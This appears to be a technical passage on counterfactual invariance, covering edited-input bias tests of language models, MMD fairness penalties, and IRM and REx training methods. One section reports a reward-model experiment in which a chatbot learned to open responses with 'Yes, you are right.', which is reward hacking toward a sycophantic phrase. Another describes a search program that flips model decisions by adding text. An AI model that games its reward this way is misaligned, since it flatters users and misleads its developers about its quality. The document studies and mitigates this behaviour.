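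An edit can also change a second attribute by accident. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely indicates only one attribute. Replacing "Emily" with "Jamal" to study race also changes the gender and perhaps the apparent social class. Young and Matthews therefore chose replacement names from the same racial group as the patient. For two models, they also changed the name and the stated gender separately to find out which change mattered.

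Human editors can make changes that no word list could. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people 65 cents each to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. Each review took about five minutes. Some editors inserted "supposed to be" before the praise, others put it in sarcastic quotation marks, and one changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes". The researchers rejected about 2% of the edits, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. When two people edited the same review, the parts they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average. The edits also left traces, since a BERT model could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

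Generative models are cheaper than human editors but may alter the meaning. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used GPT-4.1-mini to rephrase benchmark questions, then discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. They kept a rephrased version only if GPT-4.1-mini classified it as asking for the same information as the original and a second model classified each version as implying the other. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent, depending on the dataset. At an 8% error rate, about a third of questions with five paraphrases would have at least one faulty version.

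### Counting the flips

Suppose 14 of 1,000 pairs flip. The estimated flip rate is 1.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 2.3%. (This uses Wilson's formula, which is more accurate than the usual normal approximation when a rate is close to zero.)

As a rule of thumb, finding no flips in n pairs is compatible with any true flip rate up to about 3/n. With 300 pairs, for example, a rate near 1% is still plausible, because a true rate of 1% would produce no flips about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

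These calculations treat the pairs as independent. If a tester makes 1,000 pairs by trying 20 names in each of 50 reviews, a single review near the decision boundary can produce many flips. The tester should then compute the interval by resampling whole reviews, which will usually make it wider.

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the input stays the same. The tester needs to measure this noise and subtract it. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) does so by comparing two identical runs.

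Suppose the model's answer to a yes/no question is yes with probability p on the original and q on the altered version. Two runs on the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs on the altered version disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). One run on each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third gives (p − q)².

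If a model answers yes with probability 0.9 on the original input and 0.7 on the altered version, its answers to the two versions will differ 34% of the time. Most of this flip rate is noise, because repeated runs disagree 18% of the time on the original and 42% on the altered version, an average of 30%. The excess is only 4 percentage points, though the edit changed the probability of a yes by 20. Measuring noise on the original alone can be worse. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, the flip rate and the noise on the original are both 50%, so the edit appears to have no effect. Running each version many times and comparing the shares of yes answers avoids both problems.

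A model can give different outputs for the same input even when it is set to pick its most likely word every time, because the underlying software is not perfectly repeatable. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise job applicants' résumés under names suggesting different races and genders, and ran every input twice to measure this variation. Changing the name altered the wording slightly more than rerunning the model did. The average positivity of the summaries differed by no more than 0.01 between groups, on a scale from −1 to 1.

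### Does training on altered examples help?

If altered examples reveal a fault, it seems natural to train on them. Kaushik and colleagues tried this with their edited film reviews. A model trained on a positive and a negative version of each review, with the genre and plot unchanged, can't use the genre to tell them apart. The table compares BERT with an LSTM, an older kind of network that the researchers trained from scratch.

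| Training data | LSTM, original reviews | LSTM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 edits | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The LSTM trained only on the original reviews did little better than chance on the edited ones. In a simpler model that counts words, "horror" was among the strongest signs of a negative review and "romantic" among the strongest signs of a positive one, until the edited reviews were added to the training data.

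We would expect a model to do well on edits like those in its training data, so text from other sources is a harder test. On text from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, five models trained on a mix of originals and edits also beat the same models trained on an equal number of originals in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) reports a different result for natural language inference, another task from the same project. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1,700 original pairs plus 6,600 edited ones, and compared it with models trained on the 1,700 originals alone or on 8,300 unedited pairs.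 On examples from other sources, the model trained with edited pairs did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on 8,300 unedited pairs.

The model trained on edits did worse than both of the others on a test that added "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which includes a negation but leaves the correct answer unchanged. Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits strengthened an existing association between negation and contradiction, which is plausible because adding a "no" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another. They also found less variety in the edited data, which had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the same number of ordinary examples.

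If lack of variety is the problem, looser edits should work better. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, and reports better sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar sources. In some settings, training on these rewrites worked better than training on human edits. This supports the explanation, but the evidence again comes from sentiment classification, where edits had already helped. Huang and colleagues still recommend altered examples for testing, whatever their value in training.

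### Recent tests of language models

Faghih and colleagues used their paraphrases to test 13 language models, with random sampling turned off, on two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but many changes on individual questions cancelled out in the average. On one factual benchmark, a small Qwen 3 model was exactly as accurate with the original wording as with a majority vote across all wordings, but the two gave different results on 23% of questions.

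In the worst case, a model's results conflicted across wordings on 47.6% of questions. Each extra paraphrase is another chance to disagree, so this figure is not the flip rate for a single edit. Some conflicts are also less serious than the rate suggests. On the SimpleQA benchmark, another small model had conflicting results on 47% of questions but got only 1% right, so it must mostly have been switching between a wrong answer and no answer.

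GPT-4.1 solved 94% of a set of school maths problems as originally worded, but its results differed between wordings for 15% of the problems. All 13 models scored lower on this set when averaged over all wordings than with the original wording. Faulty paraphrases and training on the original problems may each explain part of the drop.

Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent. The newest models may be more consistent still. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each gave the same verdict on nine or ten out of ten moral dilemmas when the dilemmas were reworded. Ten dilemmas are too few to show whether the inconsistency has disappeared, because even a perfect score is compatible with a true consistency of only 72%.

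Irrelevant additions seem to do more damage than rewording, at least in maths. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20% when Bangla school problems included two irrelevant details. In *DAGGER* (2026), which also used Bangla problems, models trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20 points. Bangla may account for part of these losses, because it is much rarer than English in training data. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that irrelevant additions made models reason for longer, and did more harm the more closely they resembled the question.

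The harm also depends on how the added text is chosen. *JevOut* (2026) tested four models that pick from a fixed set of options. Adding one neutral sentence flipped between 2.2% and 8.4% of the decisions the models had got right. When a search program could try up to 64 additions per decision, it flipped between 61% and 73%. A model with a low average flip rate can therefore still be vulnerable to someone trying to change its answers.

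Studies that change names get very different results. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave 11 models invented decisions about matters such as hiring, loans and investments. Changing a name flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, and changing the prestige of a source flipped 5.8%. But in control pairs, changing only punctuation or a single synonym flipped about 5%, so neither average is clear evidence of bias. In finance, changing the source flipped 22.6% of decisions, but it is debatable whether those decisions should have stayed the same, because a bank's top analyst may well be more reliable than an amateur's blog.

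Young and Matthews found much higher rates in their triage study. They took 9,346 cases from the records of a Boston emergency department, changed each patient's gender and first name, and asked five models to rate the urgency of both versions from 1 to 5. The rating changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron 3 Super. These rates may be higher than Basu and Chakraborty's partly because a small shift is more likely to change a five-point rating than a yes/no decision.

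The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the less urgent rating to the female version about twice as often as to the male one. Nemotron's changes were almost evenly balanced, as a very noisy model's would also be. Gemini 3 Flash's rating changed in 11.7% of pairs, compared with 0.4% when the researchers repeated a run without any edit, so noise can't be the explanation for that model.

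Young and Matthews compared DeepSeek's ratings with actual hospital admissions and found them almost equally well calibrated for men and women, with a gap of 0.013. Comparing only the two groups would therefore have revealed little wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem, and it raised the flip rate for four of the five.

Removing the patient's name, age and gender reduced Gemini's flip rate to 0.5%, about the level of noise. This is unsurprising, because the two versions are almost identical without those details. A patient's medications and symptoms can still reveal their sex, but they are the same in both versions, so the paired test can't detect whether the model uses them. Testing that would require the record the same patient would have had as the other sex, and nobody knows what it would contain.

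## What can be tested when altered inputs are not available?

A tester can easily swap one name for another, but it is much harder to rewrite a product review so that a happy customer becomes unhappy and nothing else changes. Veitch and colleagues ask what a tester can still check with only the original inputs and a record of the attribute that should not matter.

Their standard is counterfactual invariance to that attribute, Z, written f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) in the earlier notation. Ordinary data can never verify this equation, because each input is observed with only one value of Z. Suppose Z is 0 or 1, and a model predicts "yes" for half of the inputs in each group. The data would look the same whether changing Z left every prediction as it is or flipped every prediction, with equal numbers switching in each direction.

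But ordinary data can show that a model is *not* invariant. An invariant model must satisfy certain statistical conditions, which depend on how the data arose.

### Deriving the conditions

Let X⊥ be the part of the input that Z does not affect. A counterfactually invariant model can use only X⊥, because anything else could change with Z. So if X⊥ is independent of Z in the data, the model's predictions must also be independent of Z.

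Suppose a model predicts a film's star rating Y from the text of a review X, and should ignore the film's genre Z. The reviewer's opinion shaped the text, so the label causes the input. Genre and rating may be associated, for example because fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than horror fans do. X⊥ is then related to genre only through the rating, so among reviews with the same rating it contains no information about genre. The predictions must therefore be independent of genre given the rating.

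In another example, a model predicts whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful, and should ignore whether the review is positive. Shoppers read the text before they vote, so the input causes the label. Sentiment and votes may still have a common cause (confounding). Book buyers, for instance, may write happier reviews and also vote more often. Neither sentiment nor this common cause affects X⊥, so the predictions must be unconditionally independent of sentiment.

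The condition changes if the association comes from selection, where the label and the attribute influence which examples enter the dataset. Suppose a dataset includes every negative review but only those positive reviews that received votes. Its positive reviews will then contain more of whatever makes a review helpful, so X⊥ is related to sentiment. Comparing reviews with the same label removes this relation if there is no confounding and the association is "purely spurious". An association is purely spurious if, once X⊥ and Z are known, the rest of the text gives no further information about the label.

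To see why the last requirement matters, suppose enthusiasm makes reviews longer and length makes them helpful. A short review that was still voted helpful probably has some other merit, such as expertise. Among helpful reviews, expertise is then associated with a lack of enthusiasm, so a model that uses expertise would fail the test even if it is invariant.

| How the data arise | Condition on an invariant model | Name in the fairness literature |
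|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | f(X) independent of Z given Y | Equalised odds |
| The input causes the label; confounding but no selection | f(X) independent of Z | Demographic parity |
| The input causes the label; selection but no confounding, and a purely spurious association | f(X) independent of Z given Y | Equalised odds |

The two conditions usually conflict, so choosing the wrong one can make a good model look bad. Suppose 70% of romantic comedies and 30% of horror films have good ratings. In both genres, a model that reads only general praise predicts "good" for 90% of the films with good ratings and 10% of the others, so it meets the correct condition. But overall it predicts "good" for 66% of romantic comedies and 34% of horror films, so a tester who required equal overall rates would reject it.

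The opposite mistake is possible with helpfulness. Suppose half of all reviews are detailed, whatever their sentiment. Positive reviews are voted helpful 90% of the time if they are detailed and 50% if not, while the figures for negative reviews are 50% and 10%. A model that predicts "helpful" for all detailed reviews and no others is invariant, and it predicts "helpful" for half of the reviews of each sentiment. But among the reviews that were voted helpful, it predicts "helpful" for 64% of the positive ones and 83% of the negative ones.

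### The link to fairness

If Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. Demographic parity requires the same distribution of predictions in every group. Equalised odds requires this only among people with the same true outcome. These two criteria are usually incompatible, and fairness debates often present them as rivals. One way to choose between them, using the table, is to ask how the data arose and apply the criterion that a counterfactually fair model would have to meet. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether this is ethically sound.

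Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extend the correspondence to three common situations. They find that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity when the labels contain measurement error, to equalised odds when the label influences who enters the data, and to calibration when the predictors influence who enters the data. They conclude that simple comparisons between groups can sometimes test for counterfactual fairness. These equivalences must rest on assumptions about the causal structure, because the data alone can't distinguish a model that doesn't use the attribute from one in which the attribute's effects cancel out.

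### Measuring the conditions with MMD

Veitch and colleagues turn each condition into a number using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that can be estimated from samples. If a and a′ are random predictions from one group, and b and b′ are random predictions from the other, then

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

Here k measures similarity and is close to 1 for nearly equal predictions and close to 0 for very different ones. If the two groups have the same distribution, predictions are as similar between groups as within them, so the MMD is zero. With a suitable k, such as the Gaussian kernel that Veitch and colleagues use, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same. Comparing averages can miss differences that the MMD detects. For example, if every prediction in one group is 0.5, while half of those in the other are 0.1 and half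 are 0.9, the averages are equal but the MMD is not zero.

For a yes/no label and attribute, the two measures are

marginal = MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1))

conditional = MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 0)) + MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 1), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 1)).

To test a finished model, an analyst can compute the appropriate measure on new data, then recompute it many times with the values of Z shuffled to see how large it gets by chance. For the conditional measure, they should shuffle Z only among examples with the same label.

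Developers can add the measure to the training loss as a penalty, so that the model minimises prediction loss + λ × MMD. A larger λ puts more weight on the condition and less on accuracy. Veitch and colleagues recomputed the penalty on each batch of 1,024 examples and tried values of λ from 0 to 128.

These formulas assume that the label and attribute each take only a few values. An analyst can divide a continuous attribute into bins, but some penalties make this unnecessary. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes one for the conditional case that works even when the label is not categorical.

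### Why passing is not proof

A model can meet the right condition without being counterfactually invariant, because the conditions concern whole groups and miss changes to individual predictions that cancel out. In the triage study, for example, Nemotron's many rating changes almost cancelled out. Tests of these conditions can also give misleading results if the data omit a common cause of the attribute and the input, or contain no examples of some value of the attribute.

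Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions guarantees a minimum share of predictions that would stay the same if the attribute changed, even for yes/no predictions. They also prove that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that the attribute does not affect. If the attribute affects every variable, the only invariant predictor is a constant. This is a serious problem for counterfactual fairness, because race or sex arguably influences almost everything in a person's records.

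"Almost all" here means that the exceptions are a vanishing fraction of all the ways to assign probabilities, but real data need not resemble a random assignment. Changing an actor's name in a film review leaves the other words unchanged, so a model can still use those words.

*Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2022) gives a sufficient condition for a weaker form of invariance, in which changing the attribute must preserve the *distribution* of predictions among cases with the same observed data. It assumes that the causal graph is known and that the observed variables reveal the unobserved factors behind them, which makes it possible in principle to work out how each case would have changed. Under these assumptions, a predictor is invariant in this sense if it is independent of the attribute and the other observed variables, given a suitable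 set of background variables.

A model that met this condition exactly could use little except the background variables. Quinzan and colleagues therefore penalise violations of it, using a kernel measure related to MMD that can handle continuous attributes and several attributes at once. They recommend deciding beforehand how much accuracy to give up, say five percentage points, then using the largest penalty that keeps the drop within that limit.

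In their simulations, where they could compute the true counterfactuals, a larger penalty made predictions more invariant but less accurate. They also used the method on census data to predict whether someone's income was above a threshold, without letting gender or age influence the prediction. When they estimated that the model was almost fully invariant, it was about as accurate as one that used only variables unaffected by gender and age, which is what Fawkes and Evans's result would lead us to expect.

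### The experiments on reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested whether the penalties reduce flips in practice, using BERT and Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery.

They first invented an attribute they could alter perfectly. For each review, they flipped a coin to choose one of two meaningless suffixes and attached it to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". The task was to predict whether the review gave four or five stars. They sampled the training data so that each suffix appeared with one label 70% of the time and with the other 30%. The conditional penalty was the right one because the rating shaped the text.

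Swapping the suffixes then produced exact altered copies for a stress test. The conditional penalty reduced the flip rate to 1.4% with little effect on accuracy. The lowest flip rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty made the model much less accurate on ordinary reviews.

The next experiment used sentiment as the attribute, with the star rating as a proxy. The researchers set two tasks on the same kind of reviews:

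- Predict whether a review got many helpful votes. The text causes the label, so the marginal penalty is the right one. To create confounding, the researchers required more votes for a positive review to count as helpful than for a negative one.
- Predict whether the product has the category tag "Clothing", which boots, for example, usually lack. The type of product influences the text, so the conditional penalty is the right one. The researchers created the association with sentiment by choosing which reviews to include.

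For the stress test, they replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. In both tasks, the right penalty made the predicted probabilities change less after the swaps. On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made the model *more* sensitive to the swaps than it was without a penalty. This is probably because positive and negative reviews had different shares of clothing, so even a model that ignored sentiment would predict "clothing" at different rates for the two groups. To equalise those rates, the model had to detect sentiment and compensate for it.

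The adjective swaps are a limited test, since a review can express disappointment without any of the listed adjectives. Veitch and colleagues therefore also tested the models on data with a different association between sentiment and label. Sentiment and label matched in 30% of the training reviews, and the test sets varied this share. The models without a penalty became much less accurate as the share rose, and on the helpfulness task they were worse than chance when the share reached 80%. Models with the right penalty were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set, but their accuracy fell much less as the association changed.

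The last experiment used MNLI, a dataset for the three-label natural language inference task that Huang and colleagues studied. Contradictions in MNLI often contain a word such as "not", so a model can do well by treating negation as a sign of contradiction. The annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the conditional penalty is again the right one.

Veitch and colleagues divided the examples into six groups, by label and by whether a negation word was present. The conditional penalty greatly raised worst-group accuracy and only slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every input the same label, which reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

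These experiments are good evidence that the penalties can work when the causal direction is clear and the attribute is recorded. However, the researchers created or adjusted the association in all of the Amazon tests, so they knew which penalty they should expect to perform better. An analyst who is unsure of the causal structure could choose the harmful penalty.

### When does invariance help in a new environment?

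Veitch and colleagues consider shifts that change the non-causal association between label and attribute but leave the causal relationships and the overall frequency of each label the same. They prove that, under further conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss in the training environment also has the lowest expected loss of all invariant predictors in the new environment.

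When the label causes the input, no further conditions are needed. The distribution of X⊥ given the label and the frequency of each label are the same in both environments. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X⊥) is therefore also the same, so the best way to predict the label from X⊥ does not change. If the label becomes more common, as pneumonia did in the earlier example, this is no longer guaranteed.

When the input causes the label, the association must be purely spurious and come from selection alone or confounding alone. With confounding, the effects of X⊥ and the common cause must also add without interacting. An interaction would arise if, for example, detail made book reviews more helpful but clothing reviews less so. A model trained mostly on book reviews would then learn to favour detail, which would be a mistake on a site that sells mostly clothes.

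The guarantee compares the predictor only with other invariant ones, and a predictor that uses the attribute may do better everywhere. Veitch and colleagues give an example where X is 1 only if both Y and Z are 1. For instance, critics might use the word "hilarious" in every review of a good comedy and nowhere else. A model that uses this word is not invariant to genre, because the word would disappear if the same good film were a drama. But the word is a completely reliable sign of a good film. If half of all films are good, and half of the good films and half of the bad ones are comedies, a model that predicts "good" only when the word appears is right 75% of the time. An invariant model with no other information is right 50% of the time.

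If the association is purely spurious and no value of the attribute completely determines the label, the best invariant predictor also has the lowest possible loss in the worst environment of this kind.

The penalties can also waste information if X⊥ and the attribute have a common cause. Suppose books get both happier and longer reviews. Length is then related to sentiment even though sentiment does not affect it, so the marginal penalty would discourage the model from using length.

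Invariance is the wrong goal if the attribute helps to cause the label. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, give the example of body mass index. It can contribute to a thickening of the heart muscle, and it also affects the electrocardiogram used to diagnose that thickening. A hospital with heavier patients will have more cases, so the frequency of the label changes and Veitch and colleagues' guarantee does not apply. The stable relationship is P(Y | X, V), where V is the body mass index, so the model should receive V as an input.

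Blaas and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated biomarker whose high values indicate disease in one group of patients and whose low values indicate it in the other. The second group made up 40% of the training data. When its share rose above 80%, a model that used only the biomarker did worse than random guessing. A model trained to be invariant to the group was also unreliable, while one that took the group as an input stayed close to the best possible accuracy. In a second simulation, the biomarker was so informative that all the models did about equally well. When the link between attribute and disease was spurious, including the attribute could make predictions less robust. Blaas and colleagues still recommend invariance in that case.

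### Reward models for language models

Developers have recently used these methods in training chatbots. They often collect people's preferences between pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. If people tend to prefer long or flattering responses, the reward model may learn to reward length or flattery for its own sake.

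Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, added the MMD penalties to a reward model. In one experiment, they put the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred response 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. They then trained a chatbot with the reward model and sampled 50 responses to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 responses for 92.7% of questions. The marginal penalty lowered this to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty to 19.8%.

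The larger effect of the conditional penalty fits the theory, because the researchers added the phrase based on which response was preferred. Among responses with the same preference label, the phrase was unrelated to the rest of the response. However, the experiment measures reliance on a stock phrase more than sycophancy in the usual sense, because the user always suggested the correct answer and "Yes, you are right." was therefore true.

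On other tasks, the marginal penalty sometimes did better. Wang and colleagues trained models to classify film reviews after making certain topics, such as music or acting, artificially predictive of a positive review. The conditional penalty reduced the bias most, but accuracy fell from about 74% to 59%, low enough that the bias score means little. The marginal penalty reduced the bias less and raised accuracy to 88%.

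The direction of a bias can also depend on the task. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models strongly preferred shorter answers to maths problems, whereas chatbot developers usually worry that reward models favour long responses. A fixed deduction for length would have made the bias on maths problems worse, but an MMD penalty discourages any relation between length and reward.

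*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the chatbot itself, using about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender mentioned. These pairs allowed training on direct comparisons. The reward model scored identical responses higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. Ordinary training with this reward model improved the chatbot's responses overall but made them differ more between groups.

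The researchers tried four ways to reduce these differences. In the most successful, they took the responses to both prompts, swapped the demographic words where necessary, and scored them all under the same prompt. This prevents a general preference for one prompt from looking like a difference in the quality of the responses. All four slowed the growth of bias, but none kept the chatbot as even-handed as it had been before this stage of training.

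One method, which pushed the chatbot to choose the same next word under both prompts in a pair, did well on multiple-choice tests of bias but much worse when AI judges compared the chatbot's free-form responses. The chatbot tended to insert short demographic phrases into otherwise similar answers. Demir and colleagues also had to decide which pairs should get the same response, so they sorted them into those where race or gender should make no difference, those where a good answer must take it into account, and those where either approach is acceptable. They acknowledge that people could reasonably disagree with these labels.

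## How are models trained to be invariant, and where does the training fail?

Invariant risk minimisation, risk extrapolation and group distributionally robust optimisation can work from environment labels instead of the named attribute that the MMD penalties need. All three change ERM's objective so that a low average loss is no longer enough. Below, R_e(f) is the risk, or expected loss, of a predictor f in environment e.

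### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns Arjovsky and colleagues' definition of invariance, that one classifier must be optimal in every environment, into a constraint on training. The method trains a representation Φ and a classifier w on top of it together:

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w minimising R_e(w∘Φ) in every training environment e.

This is a two-level problem because checking the constraint for a single Φ requires solving another optimisation problem in each environment, which is impractical for a neural network.

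An obvious shortcut is to fit the best classifier in each environment and penalise its distance from w. Arjovsky and colleagues show why this works badly. As Φ shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best classifiers compensate with ever larger weights on it, so the penalty jumps just where the invariant solution lies. They penalise the slope of the risk instead, because the slope is zero when w is optimal. They also fix w at 1 and let Φ output the final score, since doubling Φ and halving w would leave every prediction the same. The result is the practical form, IRMv1:

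minimise Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The penalty is positive if multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in environment e.

Coloured MNIST shows how the penalty removes colour. If the labels are +1 and −1, the loss is ½(f − y)², and a model predicts c for one colour and −c for the other, then the slope in environment e is c(c − m_e), where m_e is the average label among images of the first colour. That average is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, so only c = 0 makes both slopes zero. For shape, the corresponding average is 0.5 in both environments, so c = 0.5 also gives a penalty of zero.

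The penalty changes which rule has the lower objective only if its weight, λ, is large. The best colour rule for the pooled data has c = 0.7, a loss of 0.255 and a penalty of only 0.0049 in each environment. The shape rule has a loss of 0.375, so its objective is lower only if λ is above about 25. The objective is also non-convex, so the result of training depends on where it starts.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

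Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the risk in the worst group, max R_e(f). This maximum is also an upper bound on the risk for any mixture of the groups, because a mixture's risk is a weighted average of the groups' risks.

Group DRO doesn't prevent a model from relying on colour in Coloured MNIST if the groups are the training environments. The colour rule has error rates of 20% and 10% in those environments, so its worst-case error is lower than the shape rule's 25%. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under technical conditions, a solution that minimises the worst risk across environments is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the risks. Group DRO therefore amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments.

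If the groups are instead combinations of label and colour, group DRO would favour shape. The colour rule is wrong on every image in the two groups where colour contradicts the label, while the shape rule is wrong on 25% of each group. But this requires someone to have identified colour as the problem and recorded it.

Sagawa and colleagues used groups of this kind in 2019 for Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that they found group DRO could greatly improve accuracy on the rare groups, even when the model fitted all its training data perfectly.

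Noisy labels cause problems for the method because a group with many wrong labels has a high loss however good the model is, so training concentrates on that group. Developers can correct for this by subtracting a baseline from each group's loss if they know roughly how noisy each group's labels are.

### Risk extrapolation

Risk extrapolation (REx) extends group DRO beyond mixtures by allowing negative weights. Its minimax version, MM-REx, minimises the largest value of Σ λ_e R_e(f) over all weights that add up to 1 and are no smaller than a chosen limit λ_min. With m environments, this equals

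(1 − mλ_min) max R_e(f) + λ_min Σ R_e(f).

Setting λ_min to zero gives group DRO. A negative value extends the differences between the training environments in the same direction. In Coloured MNIST, weights of 8 and −7 on the two training environments give the colour rule an error rate of 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, the same as in the test environment. Less extrapolation is enough to favour shape, because the colour rule's error rate exceeds the shape rule's 25% once the weights pass 1.5 and −0.5.

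A simpler version, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

minimise Σ R_e(f) + β Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f)).

The researchers found V-REx more stable and more effective.

The proof that equal risks can identify causes applies to a linear system in which experimenters set each predictor to several fixed values. If a model has the wrong coefficients, equal risks imply a quadratic equation that the chosen values must satisfy. A quadratic equation has at most two solutions, so if the risks are equal at three different values of each predictor, the model must have the causal coefficients. The proof assumes that the outcome is equally hard to predict in every environment. In simulations where label noise varied between environments, REx did poorly, while IRM, which allows such variation, succeeded.

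### Results on Coloured MNIST

The table gives the accuracy of each method, with group DRO using the two training environments as its groups.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |

IRMv1 and both versions of REx came close to the 73.0% that ERM achieved on greyscale images. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues used the test environment to choose IRMv1's settings. Arjovsky's team tried random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments. The REx experiments reused those settings. Developers can't choose settings this way without data from the new environment.

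Kamath and colleagues therefore looked at the whole range of random settings, using squared loss. IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM, but the network with the lowest IRMv1 training objective did notably worse in the test environment than a model that outputs zero for every image.

The REx researchers also made versions of the dataset in which the mix of digits, labels or shades differed between the training environments. They tried 340 random settings for each level of imbalance. When the imbalance was severe, IRMv1 never beat chance, and V-REx did so in only 2.0% to 23.7% of trials, depending on the version.

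### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a simple model of the data to find when IRM must fail. The label y is +1 or −1. Given the label, the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, while the means of the spurious features depend on the environment. All the features have Gaussian noise, and the predictor takes some function of them as input.

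A small example shows the problem when that function is linear. Suppose the labels are equally common and all the noise has variance 1. One invariant feature has mean y, and two spurious features have means (2y, y) in the first environment and (y, 2y) in the second.

Each spurious feature is unstable, but their sum has mean 3y and variance 2 in both environments, so the best weight on the sum is the same in both and satisfies IRM's constraint. A classifier that uses only the invariant feature is wrong 16% of the time, compared with about 1% for one that also uses the sum. IRM minimises the loss among the solutions that meet its constraint, so it won't produce the classifier that uses only the invariant feature. If the spurious means become (−2y, −y) in a new environment, the combined classifier is wrong 93% of the time.

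A third training environment with spurious means (y, −y) would prevent this. The sum of the two features would carry no information there, and no other weighted combination of them has the same non-zero mean in all three environments.

In the general proof, a combination of spurious features that looks stable must satisfy one equation per environment and has one adjustable weight per feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if there are at least as many spurious features as environments, and the environments' means are linearly independent, IRM's best solution uses spurious features. If there are more environments than spurious features, any useful solution that meets the constraint ignores the spurious features, except in degenerate cases. When there are too few environments, a classifier using only spurious features can sometimes beat the best invariant one in training. In the example,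 a classifier using only the sum is wrong 1.7% of the time.

Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a related result, which requires about d − r + d/r environments for d inputs and a representation of rank r. With 1,000 inputs and a rank of 500, that is 502 environments. They call the result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. However, Coloured MNIST has only one spurious feature, so success there with two environments is weak evidence that two would be enough for photographs, which may have thousands of spurious features.

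### Solutions that are invariant only near the training data

When the input is an arbitrary function of the features, even training on many environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this by constructing a model that appears invariant in the training environments but behaves like a model trained with ERM outside them.

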